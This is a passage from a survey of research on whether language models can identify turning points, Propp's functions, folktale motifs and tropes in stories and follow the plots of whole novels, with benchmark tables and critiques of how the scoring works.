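| Change of plans | An event that defines the main goal | Her stepsisters leave without her, and her godmother offers to get her there | 25% | 32% |
| Point of no return | An event that commits the main characters fully to the goal | She enters the palace and dances with the prince | 50% | 51% |
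| Major setback | Everything falls apart, for a while or for good | Midnight strikes and she runs away, in rags again | 75% | 74% |
| Climax | The final event of the main story, which resolves it | The slipper fits her | 94.5% | 89% |

The TRIPOD dataset has the screenplays of 99 films and a Wikipedia synopsis of each, averaging about 35 sentences. Annotators marked one sentence for each turning point. Two annotators labeled the same five films and chose the same sentence for 16 of the 25 turning points, or 64 percent. On average, their choices were one or two sentences apart.

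A sentence's position alone is a strong clue to whether it describes a turning point. On 15 test films, a rule that ignored the text and put each turning point at its average position chose the right sentence 28 percent of the time. The best neural network, which also used those positions to narrow its search, was right 41 percent of the time. But its average distance from the right sentence was no smaller than the rule's, so its wrong choices must have been further off on average.

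### Language models on less famous films

A language model may have read essays about the structure of a famous film, so Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent films, using the length of each film's page to leave out the best-known ones. GPT-4 wrote a counterpart to each synopsis from the film's genre and a reworded version of its title and opening, for a total of 1,638. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis labeled 440 of these synopses, with three people reading each one.

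The table shows how often people and models chose the right sentence, in percent. The last column averages the five scores when choices within three sentences of the right one also count as correct.

| | Average | Opportunity | Change of plans | Point of no return | Major setback | Climax | Within three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.6 | 59.6 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 45.4 | 50.4 | 78 |
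| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 31.3 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 15.5 | 29.4 | 43.8 | 73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.6 | 46.5 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 30.1 | 35.7 | 69 |
| GPT-4 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 20.1 | 13.8 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.8 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 61 |

Trained readers scored only 46.6 percent, mostly because the scoring is strict. In the film *Fair Play*, a thriller about a secretly engaged couple at a hedge fund, the annotated climax is the sentence in which Emily threatens Luke with a knife and demands an apology. In the next sentence, she attacks him until he apologizes and breaks down crying. A reader who chose that second sentence would get no credit, despite having understood the plot. The positions the annotators chose had a correlation of 0.90, so they broadly agreed about where the turning points were.

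A model that scored 47 percent would therefore match a person, and 100 percent is not a sensible target. Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, found a similar effect when GPT-4 rated short passages for features such as dialogue and conflict. Three student annotators gave the same rating only 43 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did better on the features they agreed about more. It scored 0.79 out of 1 against the majority's ratings, but 0.95 when it had to match only one of the three.

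When near misses count as correct, Gemini trails people by 5 points instead of 15. It does as well as people on the opportunity and the climax, and the remaining gap comes from the three turning points in between. But the lenient scoring also rewards guessing from position, and Tian and colleagues report no baseline that ignores the text. If turning points vary in position as much here as in TRIPOD, always choosing each one's average position would land within three sentences of the correct answer about 70 percent of the time. Gemini's 73 percent may therefore reflect little more than the usual positions of turning points, such as a late climax.

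Knowing that a major setback usually comes three quarters of the way through a story is itself the kind of plot knowledge a trope theory requires. But this test gave the models the whole synopsis, with numbered sentences, which a model in a conversation doesn't have.

Tian and colleagues also asked models to classify each story's arc, the rise and fall of the protagonist's fortune, as one of seven types. In "man in a hole", for example, a character starts out well, gets into trouble and gets out again. GPT-3.5 was right about 20 percent of the time, and GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 were right more than 35 percent of the time. People did better. Random guessing would score 14 percent, but a stronger baseline is to always answer "man in a hole", which would be right for 31 percent of the human-written synopses and 51 percent of GPT-4's.

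All the models got much better at identifying a story's arc, and came close to human accuracy, when they were told the turning points. Being told the arc hardly helped them find turning points, though, and Gemini's average fell by 2.6 points. The models could apparently judge whether events were good or bad for the hero once they were told which events were important.

### Later models

The closest test of newer models is in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026). Models scored every sentence of the TRIPOD synopses by how likely someone retelling the story would be to include it. The researchers then divided each synopsis into fifths and measured the share of other sentences in the same fifth that the turning point outranked. Random scoring gives 0.50, and scoring later sentences higher gives 0.56. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both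 reached 0.76. A fifth of a synopsis has about seven sentences, so the turning point typically outranked four or five of the other six.

This is better evidence that models can pick out important events from the text, because a turning point's overall position helps little within a single fifth. But the models didn't have to say whether an event was a setback or a climax. TRIPOD's labels have also been public since 2019, and many people have written about its films.

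GPT-5's failure to improve on GPT-4.1 may be due more to the labels than to the models. Sterner and colleagues also asked people to choose the most important sentence in each of 500 five-sentence stories. In one, Bob's tennis serve hits Ricky on the head, Ricky faints, and Bob gives him water. The serve is the obvious choice there, but on average people's choices were as spread out as if they had been split evenly between two sentences. When a second group of five people judged some of the same stories, the two groups' rankings correlated at only 0.50. GPT-4.1's rankings correlated with people's at 0.53, so by this measure it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

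Models still have trouble when a label depends on a character's purpose. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) compared four models' labels for the parts of a story grammar with human labels. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement was 0.93 for the time of the story and 0.81 for outcomes, but individual models scored between 0.31 and 0.63 for attempts. Attempts are harder to label because the model has to work out what the character wants, while a phrase like "one morning" states the time directly.

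### Propp's functions in Russian folktales

Propp's functions depend even more on context, because he defined them partly by their place in the tale. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson produced the most detailed annotation of them, covering 15 of the Russian tales Propp studied. Two trained annotators independently labeled the tales, which total 18,862 words, and a third expert supervised the merging of their work.

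Wilmot and Keller (2021), in *Memory and Knowledge Augmented Language Models for Inferring Salience in Long-Form Stories*, used these tales to test a measure of importance that makes no mention of Propp. It builds on the critic Roland Barthes's idea that some events can't be removed without changing the story. In *Great Expectations*, for instance, the convict's threat to cut Pip's throat matters to the plot, but the way Pip's sister cuts bread and butter does not. The measure compares how well a language model predicts the text after a sentence with and without that sentence:

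```
salience = average log P(following text | story so far, with the sentence)
         − average log P(following text | story so far, without it)
```

Wilmot and Keller ranked each tale's sentences by this measure and checked whether those that carried one of Propp's functions came near the top. A perfect ranking would score 1. Theirs scored 0.319, compared with 0.213 for a random order. But ranking later sentences higher scored 0.277, which is about 60 percent of their improvement over random. They warned that 15 short tales are too few for a firm conclusion. The method also shows only which sentences matter, not which function each one has.

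Gervás and Méndez (2024), in *Tagging Narrative with Propp's Character Functions Using Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to name the functions. They used 11 synopses that Propp had labeled himself in the appendices to his book. In the zero-shot version, the models got only the synopsis and a request to annotate it. Gervás and Méndez call the other version few-shot, though what they added was a list of definitions and not worked examples. Precision is the share of the model's labels that matched Propp's, and recall is the share of Propp's labels that the model found. All figures are percentages:

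| | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, with definitions | Gemini, zero-shot | Gemini, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 38 | 37 | 41 | 46 |
| Recall | 26 | 22 | 31 | 34 |
| Labels that made some sense for the passage | 70 | 66 | 77 | 78 |
| Propp's labeled passages that got any label | 33 | 33 | 74 | 72 |
| Propp's functions applied to the wrong passage | 26 | 29 | 16 | 44 |
| Invented functions | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

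ChatGPT left two thirds of the relevant passages unlabeled, but usually agreed with Propp about the rest. Gemini labeled most of the relevant passages, but was wrong more often than right. The definitions improved Gemini's precision and recall slightly, but it also misapplied Propp's functions much more often.

One of the tales illustrates the errors. A girl called Vasilisa has a miraculous doll, and the tsar has no wife. An old woman takes Vasilisa in and buys flax for her. Vasilisa spins the flax and weaves it into fine linen on a loom that the doll has made. The old woman takes the linen to the tsar, who orders whoever wove it to sew it into shirts. Vasilisa sews the shirts and marries the tsar.

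- **Everyday meanings.** ChatGPT labeled the old woman's trip to the tsar "delivery", which in Propp's scheme means that the villain obtains information. Gemini gave the tsar's lack of a wife as an "absentation", which means that somebody leaves home.
- **Characters instead of actions.** ChatGPT labeled Vasilisa's journey to town "dispatcher", which is a type of character.
- **Misread events.** With the definitions, ChatGPT credited the doll with helping to spin the yarn and had Vasilisa present the linen herself.

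Only the last of these errors is a failure to follow the story. Most labels made some sense for their passages, so the models seem to have understood the events much better than they understood Propp's categories. Some of Propp's choices are also hard to guess. He labeled Vasilisa's stay at the old woman's house an "unrecognized arrival", although nothing in the synopsis suggests that anyone might have recognized her. No people took the same test, so we don't know how many of his labels a careful reader would reproduce.

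### Recalling a label or working it out

The models' training data included accounts of Propp's theory, and may also have included these tales and his labels for them. Learning the theory is fair, since human annotators have to learn it too, but recalling the labels would make the test unfair. Propp printed the labels in appendices, beside the synopses that Gervás and Méndez used. The models found at most a third of the labels, so they had evidently not memorized the appendices. A newer model's high score on the same tales would be harder to interpret, because it could come from memorized labels.

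ChatGPT described the theory inaccurately. When Gervás and Méndez asked it about Propp's functions, it listed 31 items, but seven were character types and five others weren't Propp's functions either. The list left out 12 of his functions, including the lack, the difficult task and the wedding. Yet in Vasilisa's tale, ChatGPT labeled the tsar's lack of a wife, the sewing of the shirts and the marriage more or less correctly. It must have used something other than its list, such as the story itself or other analyses of folktales.

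Testing models on little-known tales reduces the problem. Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik (2025), in *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*, studied versions of "Cinderella" from around the world. Folklorists classify folktales into numbered types by shared motifs. "Cinderella" is type 510A, and its 15 motifs include a cruel stepmother, helpful birds and a slipper test. On 13 versions, GPT-4.5 Preview's yes-or-no answers about these motifs agreed with human answers 98 percent of the time, or all but about four of 195.

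Arčon and colleagues then applied the model to 77 versions in English and 33 in Slovene, most of which nobody had classified before. Only three of the 15 motifs occurred in more than two thirds of the 77, so a model that recited the standard tale would have made many mistakes. The model's comments also suggest that it used the text. For stories without glass slippers, it described the shoe that appeared instead, and for those without helpful birds, it mentioned the cow or bull that helped. But the researchers checked its accuracy only on the first 13 tales, so the 98 percent figure does not apply to the Slovene ones.

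The contrast with the scores on Propp's functions is striking, but the tests differ. GPT-4.5 is a newer model and only had to answer yes or no. Most of the motifs are also concrete things or events that a model can spot without knowing their place in the plot. Even so, rewording "clothes produced by magic" as "magic clothes" changed which tales qualified, and the researchers had to specify that "flight" meant a hurried escape.

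Another test is whether models can recognize that two unfamiliar stories have the same plot. For example, a story about a man who struggles with too many deadlines and gets a raise has a similar plot to one about a couple who go through hard times and reach their anniversary. It shares less of its plot with a story about another overworked man whose boss turns him down, although the two stories about overworked men look more alike. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models did as well as people when stories with the same plot also looked alike, but often did worse than random guessing when only the plots matched. Khojasteh and colleagues had a model break each story into events and label their roles, such as "struggle", "effort" and "gain". A separate program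 then compared the labels, and it found matching plots about as well as, or better than, models that compared the stories directly.

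## Can models recognise tropes?

Few people outside folklore studies use Propp's terms, which may be one reason models named his functions so badly. Tropes should be easier, because fans have written about them at length on TV Tropes, a public wiki. Volunteers name and define each trope, give examples, and list the tropes they notice in films, books and television episodes. In *Narrative Structure in Tropes*, Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026) counted 5,794 entries for the sitcom *Friends* alone, covering 1,954 different tropes. One is the brick joke, in which a detail that seemed irrelevant returns much later as a punchline.

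These lists can serve as an answer key. If volunteers have recorded that a film contains a heroic sacrifice, a researcher can give a model the plot and check whether it finds one.

### Why a death is not yet a heroic sacrifice

The main test of this kind is TiMoS (Tropes in Movie Synopses). Chang, Su and colleagues introduced it in *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films* (2021), matching 5,623 film synopses with the lists on TV Tropes. They took the 144 most common tropes and dropped 49 that a synopsis could not reveal, such as a cameo by the director. The remaining 95 cover character traits, interactions between characters (a villain is briefly kind to someone), situations (black comedy) and storylines (an object from an early scene turns out to matter). The median synopsis is about 920 words long, and a typical film has eight or nine of the tropes.

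Chang and colleagues define a heroic sacrifice as a character saving others from harm and being killed as a result. Here are three invented stories about a ship's captain:

| What happens to the captain | He dies | He saves others | Saving them kills him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He drowns when his ship hits a rock | Yes | No | No |
| He gets his passengers ashore and dies of a fever a year later | Yes | Yes | No |
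| He gives a passenger his place in the last lifeboat and goes down with the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last story has a heroic sacrifice. A program that looks for deaths would accept all three, and one that looks for a death and a rescue would accept two. To classify all three correctly, a program has to work out why the captain died.

### How to score a list of tropes

TiMoS scores combine precision and recall, the measures that Gervás and Méndez used for Propp's functions, into a single number called F1:

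```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the volunteers listed ten tropes for a film and a model names eight, four of which are on the list. Its precision is 50 percent (four of the eight it named) and its recall is 40 percent (four of the ten on the list). Its F1, which is low if either measure is low, is 44 percent.

Accuracy would be misleading here, because the average trope appears in only 8 percent of the films. A model that always answered "no" would be right 92 percent of the time without finding a single trope. A model that always answers "yes" still gets an F1 score of 15, because its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 8 percent. Flipping a coin for every trope scores 14.

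The best system in 2021 had learned from about 4,000 labeled synopses and scored 25.00. People scored 64.87 on an easier task, reading 40 synopses and considering only ten tropes for each instead of 95. Their score also counts tropes that they thought likely but that the synopsis didn't show. When only the clear cases were counted, they scored 49.77, still well above the system's 27.48 on the same items.

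### One trope at a time

Three years later, Su, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models*, gave the test to ChatGPT and GPT-4. In one version, the model picked the tropes that applied from a list of all 95. In the other, it answered yes or no about each trope separately. Some prompts also told the model to write out its reasoning, with a definition of the trope and the sentences that supported its answer.

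| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 8 | 50 | 13.97 |
| ChatGPT, all tropes at once, with reasoning | 25 | 9 | 13.19 |
| GPT-4, all tropes at once, with reasoning | 23 | 12 or 15 | 15.33 |
| ChatGPT, one trope at a time | 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| ChatGPT, one trope at a time, with reasoning | 12 | 71 | 20.25 |
| GPT-4, one trope at a time | 20 | 44 | 27.1 |

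(The paper prints 15.33 for both GPT-4's recall and its F1. They can't both be right, because an F1 of 15.33 would imply a recall of about 12.)

When GPT-4 had to consider all the tropes at once, its F1 was close to chance because it named too few of them. The tropes it did name were on the volunteers' list almost three times as often as random ones would have been, so it wasn't guessing. When the researchers asked about one trope at a time, its recall rose to 44 percent with little loss of precision, and its F1 passed that of the 2021 system. Much of the low score therefore came from the way the researchers first asked the question.

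The two GPT-4 results also differ in whether the model wrote out its reasoning, but this seems to have mattered less. Su and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately on 100 synopses and 20 tropes, asking about one trope at a time. Reasoning raised ChatGPT's F1 from 20.57 to 24.99 and lowered GPT-4's from 29.59 to 27.91. ChatGPT mainly answered yes more often, which raised its recall from 19 to 73 percent but lowered its precision from 23 to 15 percent. GPT-4 found about as many tropes as before, with slightly more false positives. Its drop of 1.7 points is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because the test used so few synopses.

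GPT-4 did best on tropes that a single event can establish, such as an unhappy ending (55), a suicide (48) or a beheading (47). One of its worst scores was for Chekhov's gunman (7), a character who seems unimportant at first but later plays a significant role. A reader has to connect two distant parts of the plot to recognise this trope. But GPT-4 scored only 10 on the "Big 'NO!'", in which a character shouts the word in anguish. Recognising that takes no knowledge of plot, although a synopsis would seldom mention it.

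### Planted passages

To find out whether GPT-4 relied on surface clues, Su and colleagues planted passages from other films in 30 synopses. Each passage had only part of what a trope requires. "Blatant lies", for instance, must be obvious to the audience. The planted passage came from a film in which a woman lies about why she has come to Bodega Bay, and nothing in it makes the lie obvious. These are the percentages of cases in which the passage misled GPT-4:

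| Trope | What the passage was meant to leave out | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant lies | The lie is obvious | 63 | 97 |
| Kick the dog (a cruel act) | The character gains nothing from it | 80 | 97 |
| Big bad (the main villain) | The villain drives the story | 73 | 70 |

The first row is good evidence that the word "lies" had too much influence on GPT-4's answers. The other passages are less convincing. In the "kick the dog" passage, a man shoves a woman to the ground during an argument, and it's hard to see what he gains. In the "big bad" passage, an oil magnate plans to tear down the Muppet Studios, and three characters who learn of the plan set off to find Kermit the Frog. This villain seems to drive the story, at least in that passage. Su and colleagues didn't have people read the altered synopses, so we don't know how many readers would have given the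 same answers as GPT-4.

Su and colleagues also examined 30 of the tropes that a model had identified correctly. The model defined the tropes accurately, but its reasoning was unsound in 13 cases. In a film about an epidemic, for example, it identified an employee of an animal-testing facility who smuggles out an infected monkey as Chekhov's gunman, a character who seems unimportant at first but matters later. They object that no viewer would think this man unimportant. That case is debatable, but a model can evidently define a trope correctly and still apply it loosely.

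### Tropes that nobody listed

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be correct answers, because volunteers list only the tropes they happen to notice, and TiMoS counts a trope as absent if nobody has recorded it. *Overview of PicTropes, a film trope dataset* warns that volunteers probably describe popular films more fully and recognize popular tropes more often.

The wiki's growth gives an idea of how many tropes had gone unlisted. *Tropes in films* (García-Ortega, García-Sánchez and Merelo, 2020) reports that the numbers of films and tropes on the site doubled between July 2016 and April 2020, while the links between them quadrupled. The average film therefore had about twice as many tropes listed at the end of this period as at the start. Most of the tropes added to older films must already have been in those films when the earlier count was made.

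Suppose a film contains ten of the 95 tropes, but volunteers have listed only five. A perfect detector would name all ten and score 100 percent for recall, 50 percent for precision and only 67 for F1, which is close to the human score on TiMoS. The labels also describe the films rather than the synopses, so some listed tropes do not appear in the text. For example, a synopsis may mention a knife fight without saying that somebody is beheaded. In a fairer test, people would check the film for the extra tropes that a model finds.

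### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published TiMoS results for models from 2025 or 2026. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

The closest recent test covers only character types. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) had models read a film character's lines and choose the trope that fits, such as the coward or the casanova. The right answer for a man who boasts that his bulletproof fabric is "hell on the dry-cleaning bill" is the absent-minded professor. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the test with newer models in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1, at 26.2, followed by GPT-5.6-sol at 25.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24.7.

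Those scores are better than they look, because the models had 114 options and a random guess would be right less than 1 percent of the time. A few lines of dialogue may fit several types, and no human score is available for comparison. The original paper's figures for this task are unreliable, because it gives random guessing a score of 36.9, which is impossible with 114 options. Its score of 44.9 for GPT-4 is therefore not good evidence that the newer models are worse.

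In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still considered automatic detection too hard to rely on, and used the volunteers' labels for their study of *Friends*. They gave models the easier task of finding the line of dialogue that matched a trope already listed for the episode. In samples of 50, a GPT-4-class model was right 90 percent of the time, Gemini 70 percent and Llama 64 percent.

Two other benchmarks use video. TrUMAn (2021) has short clips with one trope each. *Investigating Video Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Tropes in Movies* (Su, Chao and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiM, which uses 684 whole films and the same 95 tropes as TiMoS. Given 120 frames from each film, Gemini 1.5 scored 40.74, compared with 19.54 for random guessing. Its true score may be nearer 36, because that is what the printed precision and recall imply.

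TiM also reports separate scores for the four kinds of trope. Gemini scored highest on storyline tropes, but so did random guessing. Gemini beat guessing by 19 to 22 points on every kind. On this evidence, it was no worse at recognising tropes about plot than tropes about character.

### Defining, detecting and continuing a trope

A model can know a trope in at least three ways. It can define the trope, detect it in a finished story, or continue an unfinished story in line with it. The experiments on ChatGPT show that a model can define tropes and still be poor at detecting them. In a pilot study, Su and colleagues found that models could already define tropes and give examples. Yet when definitions were added to ChatGPT's prompt, its F1 for finding tropes in the synopses fell from 13.19 to 9.93.

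Continuing a story is a different task from recognising its tropes. In TiMoS, the model gets the whole plot, including the ending, and a prompt that names the trope. In a conversation, it would have only the beginning and no label. To act out the trope of the hidden villain, it would have to respond to small early signs and still delay the treachery. It would not need to name the trope to do this, just as a novelist who has never heard of Chekhov's gunman may still bring back the quiet neighbour from chapter one. A model that can recognise a trope may also be unable to write a story that uses it.

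A trope theory needs only this last ability, and none of these benchmarks measures it. GPT-4's low scores are therefore only weak evidence against such a theory, as a perfect score from a current model would be for it. A more direct test would use pairs of story openings that differ only in the early signs of a trope, such as whether the king's adviser asks who inherits the throne. A model would continue each opening a few hundred times, and readers would record how often the adviser betrayed the king, and when. If the early sign made betrayal more common but the betrayals came at random points in the story, the model would have learned the adviser's character but not the order of events in the plot.

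## How well do models follow the plot of a whole book?

A synopsis is easier to follow than a novel because its writer has left out almost everything that doesn't matter to the plot. In a novel, a king's adviser may ask in chapter 3 who inherits the throne and commit treason in chapter 30, with hundreds of pages about other people in between. Many models now have a context window large enough for a whole novel, which gives them access to every word but doesn't guarantee that they will connect the two scenes.

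Developers often check long context windows with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they insert an unrelated sentence into a long document and ask the model to find it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is a poor test of comprehension because the inserted sentence stands out, and a model can find it without understanding anything else. GPT-4-Turbo had a perfect score on the basic version with 128,000 tokens of text but made many mistakes about novels of similar length.

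Questions about real novels have two other problems. A model may have memorized a classic, or been trained on so many summaries of it that it can answer without the book. Changing the names doesn't solve this, because GPT-4-Turbo recognized the original novels from altered excerpts and identified the changes. The whole answer may also be in one passage, such as a murderer's confession, so a model can find it without following the plot.

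### Paired claims about new novels

Karpinska and colleagues designed a test called NoCha to avoid both problems. They recruited 23 people who had already read recent novels to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. The test has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. The books average about 98,500 words. The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and has to label the claim true or false.

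An example on the NoCha website pairs two claims about *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. Guessing therefore scores 25 percent, and always answering "true" scores zero. These are some of the first results, in percent:

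| Model | Pairs | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.2 | 57.2 | 78.8 |
| Command R (best open-weight model) | 22.5 | 74.4 | 44.3 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, all scored below chance on pairs, partly because they favored one answer. A second group of readers agreed with the labels of 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4 percent, which corresponds to about 95 percent for pairs. GPT-4o judged about 77 percent of single claims correctly and was well behind people on both single claims and pairs.

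Scores rose after that. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview was the leading model in February 2025, at 67.4 percent. Much stronger models have come out since, so we can't infer much from this figure about the best models of late 2026.

### One passage or the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book someone would need to judge the claims. The table compares models that got the whole book with GPT-4o when it got only 50 excerpts, chosen by a program that looks for words from the claim:

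| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Closed models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 40% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 48% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The first row covers only 15 pairs, but the models clearly did worse when the evidence was spread out. The excerpts were out of order and made up about a sixth of a book on average. On the pairs that all the closed models attempted, GPT-4o solved 51 percent with excerpts and 58 percent with the whole book, so the order of events and the other five sixths of the text helped it surprisingly little.

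Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. On claims about a single short story, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was as much as 44.5 percentage points lower when it was given the whole collection instead of just that story. Models also made mistakes with the story alone, so length wasn't the only difficulty.

The closed models also did better on some genres than others, solving 56 percent of pairs about historical fiction, 47 percent about contemporary fiction and 39 percent about speculative fiction. A model can fill gaps in a realistic novel with general knowledge of the world, much as readers do with scripts, but it has to get the meaning of a term like "portal key" from the fantasy novel itself. Speculative novels were also longer on average, but length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because historical novels were easier than contemporary ones despite being longer.

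### Tests from 2025 and 2026

For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about 103 novels, using the books' text and encyclopedia entries. To limit the effect of memorization, they then removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. This and other filters reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124. With the whole novel in its context window, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 percent correctly and GPT-4.1 72.1 percent. Most models did worse on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well at every length up to a million tokens.

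These scores show progress, but many of the questions depend on only a small part of the book. Models given only three 512-token passages still answered 44 to 52 percent correctly. The encyclopedia entries may also favor events that a plot summary would mention, which seem to be easier than details. Pham and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on claims that another model had written from chapter outlines. Its score on new claims of this kind rose from 28 to 76 percent, but its NoCha score rose only from 17 to 32 percent. Pham and colleagues suggest that NoCha claims often depend on details that outlines omit.

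Connecting facts seems to be harder for models than handling long texts. *NovelHopQA* (2025) tests models on questions that require one to four steps of reasoning. With 64,000 tokens of text, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on four-step questions than on one-step questions, and adding more text had a smaller effect. Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, scored below 80 percent on four-step questions with 128,000 tokens.

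Knowing the overall story helps a model interpret a passage, as Bartlett's theory of schemas would suggest. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about mystery novels. The questions cover clues, motives, timelines and relationships, according to *Storyline Trees* (2026). Without most of a novel's text, Qwen2.5-72B still answered 61 percent of the English questions from a summary alone and 71 percent from ten passages. It answered 75.5 percent when it had both and the search for passages also used the summary.

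### What models get wrong

Multiple-choice scores don't show what kind of mistake a model made. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, had five models summarize 26 new novels, split the summaries into 3,158 claims and paid people who had read the books to check them. Readers accepted 91 percent of the claims from Claude 3 Opus and 69 percent of those from Mixtral, an open-weight model. The table sorts the false claims by type:

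| Type of error | Share | A model's claim | What the reader said |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business | His father bribes people to get him his dream job |
| Event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about a stolen manuscript | She never does |
| Cause | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders are meticulous | He becomes one because he abused Lilly |
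| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear, with flashbacks | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Juniper admires Athena | Nothing in the book shows this |

Half of the false claims required indirect reasoning to refute, because no sentence in the book directly contradicted them.

The table doesn't show whether summaries put events in the right order, because a summary can get the order wrong even if each of its claims is true. In their general comments, readers complained about chronology in a third of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 62 percent of Mixtral's. Part of this difference may come from how each model processed the books, since Mixtral summarized pieces of about 2,000 tokens and then merged the results, while Claude could take in most books whole. Depending on the model, 33 to 65 percent of summaries left out key events. At least a fifth of Claude's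 summaries gave too much weight to the ending.

In one NoCha example, GPT-4o confused what was true with what a character believed at the time. In a mystery novel, a publisher called Wyatt apologizes to Ernest because he believes that another writer, McTavish, gave Ernest a bad review. The reader later learns that somebody else was behind the review. GPT-4o used this later fact to reject the claim about why Wyatt apologized. A model that makes this mistake would have trouble with a plot about a traitor, which depends on what each character knows and when.

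Newer tests usually combine these errors into a single score, so it is hard to tell which ones persist. Errors about events have probably become much less common, given Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on SagaScale. Models have also improved at interpretation. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) removed quotations from literary analysis and had models supply the missing words. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human experts and 29.1 percent for the best open-weight model. It may have relied partly on memory, since critics tend to write about well-known books. There is less evidence about causes and motives. Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI describes as testing chronology and characters' mental states, has only 36 questions, so each one changes the score by nearly 3 percentage points.

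### What the tests leave out

Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025), in *NARRABENCH*, listed 50 tasks involved in understanding a narrative and compared them with 78 existing benchmarks. The data for half of the benchmarks were unavailable. They estimated that the benchmarks covered only 27 percent of the tasks well. Events, style, perspective and revelation (how a story releases information to create suspense, curiosity and surprise) were nearly absent.

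They also distinguish tasks by scale. Finding a character's name is local, because the answer is at one point in the text, while identifying the character's role is global. Between these are tasks that depend on sequence, such as judging how suspense changes. A betrayal plot depends heavily on sequence, since the reader's suspicion of the adviser should grow at the right rate. The suspense measures described earlier account for sequence, but researchers tested them mostly on short stories.

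Most benchmarks also assume that each question has one correct answer. That works for asking who the murderer is, but careful readers can disagree about why a character forgave someone or what the moral is. Hamilton and colleagues argue for tests that allow a range of answers to such questions.

### Playing a character at the right point in the story

Errors about a character's state matter most when the model has to play that character. In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's portrayal changes as the character does. For each of 87 characters in 19 novels, language models identified ways the character changes and divided each change into phases. Harry Potter, for example, moves from wanting wrongdoers punished to forgiving them. The researchers then asked the same question at every phase. If a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later, the early Harry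 should refuse, the middle one should hesitate and the late one should agree.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 100 by comparing them with a reference answer for each phase. On five novels for which people had checked the changes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored as follows:

| What the model got | Score |
|---|---|
| The character's name and the chapter | 52.4 |
| Also six relevant passages from the book so far | 56.7 |
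| Also summaries of the last five chapters (no passages) | 57.2 |
| An account of how the character had changed so far | 62.4 |

The account beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points on scenes taken from the novel, but by 5.2 points on new situations in the novel's world and 7.7 points on situations outside it. In the last two cases, the model can't copy what the character did and has to work from what he is like by that point in the story.

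Two other models did almost as well when given a label for the change and the current phase as when given the full account. They could apparently play the right phase once they knew which it was, but often didn't work it out for themselves. But the label gives away part of the answer, and the same automatic process produced both the account and the reference answers. None of the models received the whole novel, so the test doesn't show how well they would track the character while reading it.

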